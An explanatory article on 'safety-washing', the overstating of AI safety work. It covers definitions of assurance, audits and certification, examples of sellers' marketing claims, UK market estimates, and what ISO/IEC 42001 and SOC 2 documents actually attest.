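# Commercial use of "AI safety" branding and the risk of safety-washing

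## What is safety-washing, and how does it differ from ordinary exaggeration?

Safety-washing means giving the impression of more AI safety work, or better results from it, than the evidence supports. The word is modelled on *greenwashing*, an older term for misleading environmental claims. Writers first used it mostly for companies that build AI, but it applies equally to firms that sell AI safety services: consultancies, auditors, certifiers, makers of compliance software and training providers. Customers use these firms partly to find out whether an AI system is safe and partly to show others that it is. Some of the work is careful and useful, but outsiders often cannot tell which work that is from the label.

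Suppose a developer sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It hires a consultancy, which compares the developer's AI policy, incident plan and staff training manual with a checklist. The consultancy then issues a "Safe AI" badge without asking the chatbot any questions. The developer displays the badge on its website, where the manager of a pharmacy chain sees it and decides to buy the chatbot.

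Taken literally, the badge means that the developer has written policies on every topic in the checklist, and the consultancy could truthfully defend it on that basis. The manager took it to mean, roughly, that this chatbot will not tell a customer to take a dangerous dose. The consultancy's evidence is a set of documents showing what the developer had put in writing by a certain date. They do not show whether the staff follow the policies or how often the chatbot gets a dose wrong.

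Safety-washing creates a gap between what a reasonable buyer infers and what the evidence supports, whereas ordinary exaggeration is usually in the statement itself. A developer who boasts of "the friendliest chatbot in the business" has stretched the truth, but buyers know to discount such boasts, and the manager can check for friendliness in an afternoon. With the badge, every word that the consultancy would have to defend may be true. A rare, dangerous error is also unlikely to turn up in an afternoon's trial, so the manager has to rely on someone else having looked for it.

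The pharmacy manager made two mistakes that are named in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. An *expectations gap* is the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and the more limited job the auditor took on. An *abstraction error* is a wrong conclusion that someone reaches by treating an examination of one part as enough to judge the whole.

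### The basic terms, applied to one product

Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, research for a UK government unit, notes that organisations can mean different things by the same term. The medicines chatbot can illustrate the common definitions.

*Assurance* is the broadest term. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation. For AI, that something is how trustworthy the system is. Assuring the chatbot would mean collecting its answers, judging them against a benchmark and reporting the result to the people who need it. The guidance adds that this work should be based on agreed technical standards: "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

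An *evaluation* is a test of what the system does. Suppose pharmacists ask the chatbot 1,000 questions and mark 30 of the answers as dangerous. That finding is valuable, but it is not a pass or a fail. *Red-teaming* is a kind of evaluation in which testers look for the chatbot's faults by trying to trick it into giving harmful answers.

An *audit* adds criteria and a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An auditor might start from a rule that no more than one answer in a thousand may be dangerous, and conclude that the chatbot breaks it. But the term covers very different examinations. The UK government distinguishes a *bias audit*, in which the auditor checks a system's inputs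 and outputs for unfairness, from a *compliance audit*, in which the auditor reviews whether an organisation follows its own policies and the law. The chatbot could pass both without anyone checking the doses it gives.

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines *certification* as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. The Swiss government's *Accreditation and certification* adds processes and persons to the list, so a buyer needs to ask who or what was certified. It might be the chatbot, one employee who passed a course, or the developer's *management system*, meaning how the company assigns responsibilities, handles complaints and reviews risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard for AI.

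*Accreditation* applies to certifiers, not to AI products such as chatbots. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK, confirms that a certification body is competent and impartial for a particular scheme. ISO says that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable, so the consultancy in the example can design and award its own badge. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that certifications of competence in AI assurance already existed, but that their quality was hard to establish and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

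Each of these exercises has a *scope*, meaning the systems, sites, period and questions it covers. The pharmacists' test might cover questions in English about adult doses, put to the version on sale in May. A June update would fall outside that scope, and so would a parent's question about a toddler. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often. They want auditors to attach explicit conditions to each finding and withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold.

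### From greenwashing to safety-washing

By the seventeenth century, *whitewashing* meant hiding faults under a clean surface. The biologist Jay Westerveld coined *greenwash* in a 1986 essay on the hotel industry, where signs asked guests to reuse their towels to help the environment while the hotels saved on laundry. Other critics then borrowed the suffix *-wash*.

By the end of the 2010s, critics were accusing the technology industry of *ethics washing*. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines this as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would demand real concessions. It cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley, which found that speakers at industry events routinely presented ethics as self-regulation that would hold off government rules. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) describe the same condition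 as ethics becoming a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint. They also counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website. In 2024, the peak year for both words, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times, and "ethics" and its variants seven times. Word counts don't measure the quality of a company's safety work, but these suggest that companies now use "safety" where a critic of ethics washing might have expected "ethics".

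*AI washing* misleads people about the technology, whereas safety-washing misleads them about the care someone took over it. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) uses the term for firms that exaggerate or invent the AI in their products, for instance by relabelling a fixed set of rules as "AI-powered". *AI-washing* (2025) extends it to firms that play down their use of AI. The medicines chatbot may be as capable as its developer advertises even if its safety badge is unjustified. The two ideas overlap in one category of Elsayed's typology, "ethics/trustwashing", where a firm promotes responsible AI but has no governance or controls to support the claim.

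Scholl (2022) gave an early statement of the newer idea in *Safetywashing*, a July 2022 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Scholl predicted that as money and attention flowed into AI alignment (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), more people would have a reason to overstate how much their projects helped alignment. Scholl's example was a new company that planned to train AI models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the plan would do more harm than good, but admitted to knowing it only from the company's website. The word itself seems to be older, since one reader replied that people working on AI ethics were already using it in 2018.

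Lizka Vaintrob, in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defined safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this is not the case. Vaintrob listed four tactics:

- choosing whichever approach to safety is convenient, and concentrating on that;
- talking about "safety" while meaning other things the public might want from AI, such as freedom from bias or hatefulness;
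- starting or enlarging a safety team and featuring it in the media, without giving it much power;
- promoting the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy.

Vaintrob was writing about AI developers, but most of this also applies to sellers of safety services. A consultancy, for example, can choose a checklist that its clients will pass. The last tactic fits the definition less well, because someone who ridicules a worry is not claiming to have dealt with it.

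The word's use has continued to change. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applies it to capability improvements that researchers misrepresent as safety advances. Brundage and colleagues write that public scepticism about corporate safety-washing is rising, but they do not measure the rise.

### Why "safety" is easy to stretch

One reader objected to Vaintrob's second tactic, arguing that making an AI system unbiased and inoffensive is part of making it safe, and that the new word could be used to attack anyone with a different view of the best approach. Vaintrob called this a good point but maintained that the aims are worth telling apart. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found that specialists also disagree about what belongs to the field. Some researchers use the term to mean preventing any harm from AI, some to mean preventing catastrophe from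 future systems, and others to mean a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of finding and reducing hazards in engineered systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad sense, partly because it includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation that the field has often treated as marginal.

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose separating the two by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. By these definitions, a self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but still vulnerable to remote hackers, and a medical system can guard its data well while harming patients through bias. But the *International AI Safety Report*, which they cite, includes malicious use under safety.

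Governments have also changed what counts as AI safety. When the UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, The Independent reported. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other government programmes were handling.

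So a seller can pick from at least six meanings, and the chatbot could satisfy any one of them while failing the others.

| Sense of "safe" | A claim that could be true of the chatbot | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe | It gives no useful help with making a biological weapon | Whether it gets doses right |
| Reliability | It answers ordinary dosing questions correctly | Whether an attacker can make it answer wrongly |
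| Security | Outsiders cannot reach customers' records | Whether its answers are correct |
| Fairness | It is as accurate in Polish as in English | Whether it is accurate enough in either |
| Content filtering | It refuses to write obscene or hateful text | Whether its polite answers are dangerous |
| Legal compliance | The developer has met every legal duty that applies | Whether the law deals with this danger at all |

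Each claim in the middle column is useful, but a seller who shortens one of them to "safe" can mislead a buyer who takes the word to mean another.

### The four forms

The simplest form of safety-washing is a false statement, such as a developer announcing that an independent laboratory tested its chatbot when none did. A buyer who asks for the report and then checks with the laboratory will usually find out.

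A claim that is true only in a narrow sense but presented as a broad one is harder to catch, because there is real work behind it. The "Safe AI" badge is one example. Another is an advertisement for a chatbot "independently tested for safety" when the only test was for obscene language. Buyers can catch such claims by checking what the work covered, if the seller publishes it.

Safety-washing can also involve a real process that has no effect. The developer appoints an ethics board that meets every month and keeps honest minutes but has no power to delay a release, or it pays for a thorough audit and fixes nothing. Vaintrob's example of a well-publicised safety team without much power fits this pattern. To detect it, a buyer would have to ask which decisions changed as a result of the process, not just check that the meetings took place. This test is imperfect because a good board will sometimes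 find nothing to change, which is different from having no power to change anything.

With borrowed authority, the seller uses the name of a respected body that has not vouched for the product. ISO, for example, writes standards but certifies nobody, so no company can truthfully call itself "certified by ISO", and ISO does not permit the use of its logo in connection with certification. An outside certification body can legitimately issue a certificate *to* an ISO standard, but buyers can easily miss the difference in a sales brochure. A looser version is the claim that a product is "aligned with" government guidance when nobody in government has looked at the product.

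The forms overlap. If the consultancy put a university's crest on its badge because one of its advisers teaches there, it would be both presenting a narrow truth broadly and borrowing authority.

### Intent, and modest services

Safety-washing doesn't require anyone to lie. Scholl was sure that people who earnestly care about the environment put up some of those hotel signs, and guessed that the signs do slightly more good than harm. A safety claim can also become exaggerated in good faith. A consultant writes that the documents "address the main safety topics", a salesperson changes this to "reviewed for safety", and a web designer with room for only two words shortens it again. All three may believe what they wrote. The pharmacy manager still ends up with the same unsupported belief as if someone had planned it, which is why the definition depends on the impression and the evidence. Intent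 affects how harshly to judge the seller, and legal tests of deception have their own rules about it.

Critics can also go too far by dismissing every limited safety service as a sham. Bietti (2022) describes a similar mistake in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, which uses "ethics bashing" for the habit of trivialising ethics and moral philosophy and treats it as the parallel error to ethics washing. The UK government describes assurance services that range from those needing full access to a system's inner workings to those needing only the relevant documents, so document review is a recognised kind of work. It might reveal that the developer has no plan for withdrawing a faulty update, and it may be all a small company can afford. The consultancy could keep its checklist and its fee but change the badge to read, "We read three policy documents in March. We did not test the chatbot."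 The manager would then know to arrange a test before buying.

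## Who sells AI safety services, and what do they promise?

Sellers of AI safety services range from global accounting firms to start-ups with one or two services. Depending on the seller, the client may receive a report, a certificate, a software subscription, a list of successful attacks or an insurance policy.

### What the client gets

Large accounting firms sell outside reviews of how companies run their AI. EY's *Assurance in an AI world* lists reviews of a client's governance, data sources, training procedures and AI suppliers, and monitoring of systems already in use. An auditor might check whether a model has become less accurate since its launch, or trace a figure in the accounts back to its source data. The intended customers are mainly companies whose AI affects their financial reporting. EY describes much of this in the future tense, as services that experience "will give rise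 to", so it is hard to tell which ones a client could buy today. Tim Gordon, co-founder of the consultancy Best Practice AI, expressed a similar view in *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), published by ICAEW, the accountants' professional body for England and Wales. He said more assurers were probably trying to work out what they should be doing than doing it.

Specialist assessors do similar work on a smaller scale. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells what it calls accredited AI assurance. Its chief executive criticised a White House deal on AI in a Fortune magazine article, which carried a note that Schellman provides the services under discussion (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Such notes are useful because much of the writing on the need for AI assurance comes from firms that sell it.

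Certification bodies include BSI, the UK's national standards body, which examines an AI system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that it performs as intended. The UK government says the service is based on technical standards including ISO/IEC 24027, which covers ways of measuring bias. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that BSI added schemes in October 2026 for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management. Accounting firms are also moving into certification. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (isaacobannon, 2026) reports that the accounting firm Aprio gained accreditation in July 2026 to certify organisations to an international AI governance standard.

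Compliance-software firms sell tools for keeping track of AI systems and their risks. Credo AI's platform lets a company register its AI systems and suppliers, score their risks, route approvals and look for AI that staff are using without permission. The platform also incorporates AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

Red-teaming firms attack the client's system and report which attacks worked. Their work overlaps heavily with cybersecurity, where the equivalent is *penetration testing*, an authorised attempt to break in. In *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), a survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AI security firms mentioned penetration testing more often than any other service. Tests of AI systems often include attempts to manipulate a model's behaviour. Larger providers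 also offered design advice and risk management, while smaller ones typically had only one or two AI services.

Some certification schemes serve a single industry. ABC UK, which audits magazine and newspaper figures for advertisers, sells an "ethical AI certification" to media and advertising organisations. Its October 2026 announcement, *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media*, presents the certification as a way to give consumers, advertisers and regulators greater confidence in how these organisations use AI.

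The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurer, launched a certification in October 2026 with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Armilla, another AI insurer, sells liability cover to companies that use AI and performance warranties to companies that sell it. Such a warranty gives the buyer some financial protection if the product underperforms, but it is not a finding that the product will perform.

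Prices are hard to compare. Neither EY nor Armilla lists a price in its pitch, but DSIT asked 48 AI security providers to estimate what one client pays in a year for each of their most popular services. Of the 236 services, 35% cost the client nothing and 37% cost £50,000 or more. Many providers said they had no average customer, because the price depends on the client's size and how much it wants tested. A few were still at the proof-of-concept stage and had no settled price.

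### Counting the sellers

The most widely quoted figures come from DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). It estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK, employing 12,572 people and generating about £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services they bought to produce it.

| Kind of firm | Estimated number |
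|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms that also sell assurance | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters | 33 |

Only about one in six of the 524 firms was a specialist, though specialists contributed £0.36 billion of the total. The largest group was AI developers, so 524 is not the number of independent examiners a buyer could hire. A year later, the UK government cited the same research for both "over 524 companies" in the market and an estimated 161 "UK-based assurance firms". The gap suggests that the count depends heavily on the definition used.

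Frontier Economics produced the estimate. The main report does not explain how Frontier decided which firms to include, but similar studies have started from what companies publish about themselves. For its study *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?*, Frontier and its partner glass.ai crawled the web to collect more than two million British businesses' descriptions of their own services. Another government study, DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025), combined machine-learning analysis of websites with a classification scheme. If the 524 firms were identified in a similar way, a firm could be counted by advertising the service.

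Firms can describe themselves very differently from how outside researchers classify them. Desk researchers classed 9% of UK software security firms as specialists, whereas 71% of the firms that answered DSIT's survey described themselves that way. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the survey let a firm call itself both a specialist and a generalist and the sample was not representative. According to the survey's report, the firms' own answers are probably closer to the truth because they came from direct contact. Asking firms directly is a reasonable way to find out what they offer, but it does not show how well they do it.

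The count of 524 assurance firms doesn't measure the quality of what they sell. It would include a firm that resells a checklist as well as a careful testing laboratory. DSIT reported that the UK had no system for checking whether assurance products could identify and reduce harms from AI, and in September 2025 the UK government still called their quality "currently unclear".

The number of specialists had risen from 17 in a 2023 government study to 84. DSIT reads this as significant growth, although some of the rise could come from a change in method. DSIT forecast that the market would reach £6.53 billion in 2035 if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years. By 2025 the UK government was forecasting more than £18.8 billion if barriers to widespread AI adoption come down. The trade association techUK repeated the 2024 value and the higher forecast in *DSIT's AI assurance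 roadmap takes its next step*.

Newer official figures exist only for AI security, a narrower field. DSIT reports 111 UK providers of AI security in 2026, up from 66 the year before. International comparisons are limited. DSIT found that the UK's AI assurance market was larger relative to economic activity than those of the United States, Germany and France, though the American market could still be much larger in absolute terms.

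### Reading the sales pitches

The sellers named here illustrate the market and do not represent it. Four of them show how much the pitches differ.

| Seller | Leading words | Standard named | Scope | Evidence offered | Limit in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL Solutions (certifier) | Safety certification | UL 3115, which it wrote itself | A specific product or model in a specific context | Its own testing and assessment | Does not declare AI "safe" in a broad sense |
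| EY (accounting firm) | Trust, transparency, independent verification | No AI standard | Governance, data, models, agents, security | Its auditing skills and its own use of AI | None |
| Credo AI (software) | Trusted AI, independent agent assurance | AIUC-1 | AI agents | Rankings by Fast Company and Forrester | Promises a "path to" an audit, which is less than an audit |
| Armilla (insurer) | A "fail-safe" against AI risks | None for its own cover | Liability of AI users; performance of AI products | "Deep technological insight" | Admits that ways of measuring AI risk are still maturing |

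Only UL Solutions, an American testing and certification company, leads with the word "safety", and it also has the most explicit disclaimer. The others prefer "trust", "governance" or "assurance". They may be using their customers' vocabulary. In interviews for DSIT, people in recruitment were more familiar with "ethical AI", those in the vehicle industry with "trustworthy" or "responsible" AI, and those in finance with "risk management". The choice of word is therefore weak evidence of how thorough a service is.

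In the evidence column, UL Solutions offers a test of the client's product, whereas EY and Credo AI mostly offer support for their own reputations. A buyer could reasonably use an analyst's ranking to shortlist software, but the ranking doesn't show whether the buyer's own AI agents behave properly.

Armilla's "fail-safe" is the boldest word in the table. Engineers use it for a design that ends up in a harmless state when something breaks, such as a train brake that locks when it loses pressure, whereas liability insurance pays money after the harm. In *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, expects insurance to deal mainly with legal liability and considers it unsuited to some kinds of AI risk. Armilla's own post, *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026), is more careful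 than the slogan beneath it, and says that insurers cannot price AI risk accurately without better ways to measure it.

### How a claim widens

In its own documents, UL Solutions broadens its claim about what its AI testing shows. The narrowest version comes from an interview in which the company quotes its chief scientist, Robert Slone, as saying that its role is to assess how a specific product or model behaves in a specific context. He calls this "an important distinction" from declaring AI safe in general.

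UL Solutions makes a slightly broader claim in its announcement of the service, saying that a product that meets the criteria may earn the UL Mark, "indicating compliance with safety requirements". It explains there that these requirements are its own, written for technologies that have no established UL standard. A reader who misses that explanation could easily suppose that regulators or an international committee had set them.

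UL Solutions goes further in its press release about the first two certified companies. It writes that the companies have shown that "AI-enabled systems can meet strict requirements" without compromising reliability or readiness for regulation. Two examples are enough to prove that something *can* happen, so the claim is defensible, but it refers to AI-enabled systems in general rather than the two products. The standard paragraph at the end of the release describes the UL Mark as "a recognized symbol of trust in our customers' products", without mentioning context.

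Clients can then use the claim in their own marketing. UL Solutions' sales page gives them a reason to do so, telling prospective clients that third-party assessment helps them "differentiate their brands and strengthen user confidence". A client that advertised its product as "UL-certified safe AI" would omit the specific context, the author of the criteria and the chief scientist's distinction. Its customers would see a familiar mark and have to look for those details themselves.

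None of these statements is false, and UL Solutions published the narrow version openly. The company also sells a partial remedy. SecurityInfoWatch's *UL Solutions Unveils New Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* mentions a separate service that verifies clients' marketing claims, along with an advisory service on adopting AI responsibly.

### Why companies buy

Most buyers seek assurance to protect their reputation, according to the economic analysis for DSIT. AI security providers who saw strong interest, however, most often told DSIT that their clients wanted protection against data breaches, with regulation another frequent reason. These are sellers' accounts, and sellers may prefer to think that their clients care about the substance. But the two findings can both be right, because a data breach costs a company money directly, whereas a biased or unreliable AI system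 may hurt other people first and the company only when those people find out.

Regulation creates the firmest demand because companies cannot skip a check that the law requires. Gordon told ICAEW that the European Union's AI Act was the "main game in town", even for British firms, since they must comply with it to do business in Europe. UK buyers were also looking to New York's law on bias audits, according to a study by a group of British regulators that DSIT cites. In the United States, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a "growing chorus" in favour of independent assessment, with proposals in state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. Many of these have yet to be adopted, and uncertainty can also hold back demand. Wahl reports that many organisations are waiting to see the rules before they spend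 anything.

A hospital or ministry can refuse to buy AI systems that haven't been independently examined, which forces its suppliers to find an examiner. Wahl considers this use of procurement too rare and wants governments to favour bidders with assurance now and require it later. DSIT reports that the British government said in 2024 that it hoped to build a free self-assessment tool into its own purchasing. That would encourage suppliers to examine themselves, but not necessarily to pay an outsider to do it.

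In theory, insurance and AI assessments reinforce each other. An insurer that can tell careful companies from careless ones will charge the careful ones less, which gives companies a reason to pay for an assessment. More assessments then produce better data on what goes wrong, which makes premiums more accurate. The first step is the weakest. Partnership on AI warns that AI insurance needs many of the same foundations as AI assurance, so it cannot simply be used to drive the growth of the assurance market. In 2025 Gordon told ICAEW that companies could still get insurance without AI assurance. A year later Wahl wrote that most policies were "silent" on AI, neither covering it explicitly nor excluding it. The AICPA and AIUC certification is an attempt to start the cycle of assessments and better-priced insurance.

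The evidence that assurance matters to investors is mostly a plausible argument. According to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests that assurance can signal to investors that a company has meaningfully reduced its risk of an expensive or embarrassing failure. This does not show that investors read the reports or pay more for companies that have them.

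Wahl attributes limited demand for AI assurance to low awareness of AI's risks, ignorance that assurance services exist, fear of exposing trade secrets and the belief that an in-house team is enough. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* adds that assurance has *positive externalities*, meaning that some of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. If an audit stops a recruitment tool from rejecting qualified applicants, for instance, the applicants benefit but the employer pays for the audit. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore buy less assurance than would be best for everyone.

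### The case for outside help

The sellers' best argument is that developers are poorly placed to check themselves. Developers know their systems best, but DSIT points out that they may lack the legal, ethical and sociological expertise that good assurance needs, and may accept risks that their users would not. Members of the public in its focus groups said they would not trust assurance only from a profit-seeking developer. Wahl, speaking from the seller's side, says internal red teams are valuable but outside work carries a different kind of credibility with users and regulators. An outside firm paid by the developer also seeks a profit, so its independence is a matter of degree.

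A company that licenses an AI model, such as a bank or a recruitment agency, may want outside help because nobody on its staff can test the model. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders for DSIT, only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with existing UK rules, and only 35% were familiar with red-teaming. An experienced assessor can tell such a company which rules apply, what to ask its supplier and what to monitor after launch.

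How much the assessor can do depends on access. The UK government says that assurance providers may need to see training data, the model or records of how the company manages it. It says clients sometimes refuse, either to protect commercial secrets or because they don't realise how risky their systems are.

The argument for outside help is easiest to check with penetration testing and red-teaming. If a tester gets a customer-service chatbot to reveal another customer's address, the client can repeat the attack, fix the fault and try again. That result is useful whatever the seller calls the service, but a failed attack is weaker evidence, since a better tester might have succeeded.

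## What does an AI certificate or audit report attest?

To reassure buyers, an AI supplier can produce several kinds of document that cover different things. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation runs its AI work. A SOC 2 report covers a company's safeguards for its customers' data and systems, and an AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular AI agent. Under the European Union's AI Act, suppliers of high-risk AI systems will also have to declare that each system meets the Act's requirements.

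| Document | Who issues it | What the examiner looks at | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | How an organisation manages its AI | Normally three years, with a check each year |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | An accounting firm | Whether the safeguards are well designed | A single date |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An accounting firm | Whether the safeguards also worked | Usually six to twelve months |
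| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC, the insurer that wrote the standard | One or more AI agents and the controls around them | A year, with new tests each quarter |
| EU declaration of conformity | The system's provider, in some cases after an outside assessment | One high-risk AI system | Until someone substantially modifies the system |

### ISO/IEC 42001

An auditor who certifies a company against ISO/IEC 42001 examines who is responsible for each AI system, how the company assesses risks, what records it keeps and how it corrects mistakes. *ISO 42001 Certification UK*, a sales page from the certifier CertPro, says the company sets the scope. A company with ten AI products could therefore include only one. CertPro says a certificate requires conformity with every mandatory clause and with the applicable controls in Annex A, the standard's list of safeguards. A company can leave out a control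 if it can justify doing so.

A company's failure to meet a requirement is called a *nonconformity*. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rulebook for bodies that certify management systems, a nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to work as intended. The certifier must confirm that the company has corrected any major nonconformity before it issues a certificate, but it can accept a plan for correcting a minor one.

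Suppose the developer of the medicines chatbot requires a pharmacist to review every reported dosing error within two days. If nobody has reviewed a report for six months, the auditor should record a nonconformity. But if the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the pharmacist reviews the report the next morning, the developer has followed its rule and the auditor may have nothing to record.

Brown (2026) likewise argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that a company can have excellent governance documents and still use a hiring model that produces biased results, and that a management-system audit will not catch the bias. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells audits of AI systems, so it gains if buyers conclude that they need more than ISO/IEC 42001. But this limit of management-system audits follows from what the standard covers, and Brown also calls such audits "incredibly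 valuable" for their own purpose.

An AI certificate is usually less informative than the assessment report that comes with it. Under UL's *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026), a successful client receives both, and the report documents the assessment and the criteria. UL carries out surveillance while the certificate is valid, and the certificate expires automatically at the end of that period. A client that has subcontracted any of the design or operation of its AI must direct the subcontractors to cooperate too, which matters because many companies build their products on another company's model.

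### From standard to certifier to accreditation body

An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate usually depends on three kinds of organisation. ISO and the IEC jointly publish the standard, a certification body audits the client, and an accreditation body, normally a national one, vets the certification body.

The accreditation body needs rules to check certifiers against. An auditor could satisfy ISO/IEC 17021-1, which also applies to fields such as food safety, without knowing much about AI. In 2025 ISO and the IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which applies only to bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), an announcement by Estonia's national standards body, explains that certifiers must be competent to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI, including the problems AI raises in ethics, data quality,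 risk and transparency. The standard also covers certifiers' structure, resources and procedures, according to iTeh Standards' summary, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

Its clearest rule concerns conflicts of interest. A certifier may not consult for its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or act as their external data protection officer. NABCB, an Indian accreditation body, quotes the clause in the checklist it uses to examine certifiers' paperwork, *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). Without the rule, a firm could design a client's risk process and then certify that the process was sound. The client can still choose and pay its certifier, which is another conflict of interest.

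An unaccredited certifier might do the same audit and do it well, but no accreditation body has checked its auditors' competence or made sure it follows the ban on consulting. UL's terms, for example, let accreditors sit in on assessments, which gives auditors a reason to be thorough. An accredited certificate is also easier to transfer between certifiers. ERM CVS's *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System* offers to take over accredited certificates after reviewing their status, scope and audit history.

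A buyer can check a certifier's accreditation in a few minutes by finding the accreditation body's name on the certificate and looking up the certifier in that body's register. The entry should mention ISO/IEC 42001, because a firm accredited to certify information security may not be accredited to certify AI.

Sellers sometimes confuse certification with accreditation. Salesforce, the business software company, announced that it had "achieved ISO 42001 accreditation" for three of its AI products, when it had achieved certification. The mistake probably misleads few people about Salesforce, but it makes it harder to ask the real question, which is whether the certifier was accredited.

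### Reading one announcement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, bought an ISO/IEC 42001 certification and announced it in January 2025. In the announcement, Anthropic describes the certification as "accredited certification" under the standard "for our AI management system". It names the certifier, Schellman Compliance, and the accreditation body, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), so a reader can check both. It also lists what the certification covers, including assigned roles and responsibilities and measures to give users appropriate information.

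As worded there, the certificate covers a management system. On a separate help page, Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and directs users of the consumer versions to another page. The list may therefore not apply to the free chatbot. The formal scope statement on the certificate would settle whether the chatbot is covered, and Anthropic invites customers to request its compliance documents.

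Here is how far a certificate with that scope would support five claims that a reader might draw from it.

| Claim | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a risk process | Yes | The standard requires one, and an accredited certifier checked for it |
| The company follows the process | Partly | Auditors look at a sample of records and staff, and come back at intervals |
| The model was tested | Weak | Auditors may see records of the company's own tests, but the certificate reports no results |
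| The model is safe | No | The standard sets no limit on how often a model may cause harm |
| The company complies with the AI Act | No | The Act has its own requirements, which differ for different systems |

The third row is the easiest to misjudge. A company with a good management system will probably test its models, because testing is an obvious way to manage risk, and Anthropic publishes a great deal about its own testing. But the reader would have to assess that evidence separately. The certificate would look the same whether the tests had gone well or badly, as long as the company had handled the results according to its own procedures.

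In its announcement, Anthropic hopes the certification will give partners and the public further assurance of "our strong commitment to AI safety". This fairly describes what a company shows by submitting to an audit, but a hurried reader could take it as a finding about the models. Salesforce's announcement goes a little further and refers to managing AI "responsibly, safely, and in compliance with laws". Those words describe the company's commitment, so the announcement does not quite claim that the auditor checked its compliance with the law. However, Salesforce names the products (Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI), which makes the scope easier to find.

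### SOC 2 reports

Business customers of cloud software often ask for a SOC 2 report before they hand over their data. The AICPA governs the scheme, and an independent accounting firm examines the software company's *controls*, meaning safeguards such as limits on who can open customer files, backups and procedures for handling a break-in. Every examination covers security, and the software company decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

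A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, which is six to twelve months according to Fini's *What is the AIUC-1 standard*, a software vendor's guide. If a company's rule is to cancel the passwords of departing staff within a day, a Type 1 auditor can read the rule and look at the system that carries it out. A Type 2 auditor also picks some of the people who left during the period and checks when their passwords stopped working. Type 2 is much stronger evidence if the auditor actually did the tests, which critics dispute for some allegedly false reports.

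A SOC 2 audit does not produce a simple pass or fail. The auditor lists *exceptions*, cases in which a control did not work, and gives an overall opinion. If the problems are serious enough, the auditor gives a *qualified* opinion, approving the controls except in certain respects, or an *adverse* opinion. A company can truthfully say that it has a SOC 2 report even if the opinion is qualified. Buyers have to read the opinion and the exceptions in the report, because the logo on the company's website shows neither.

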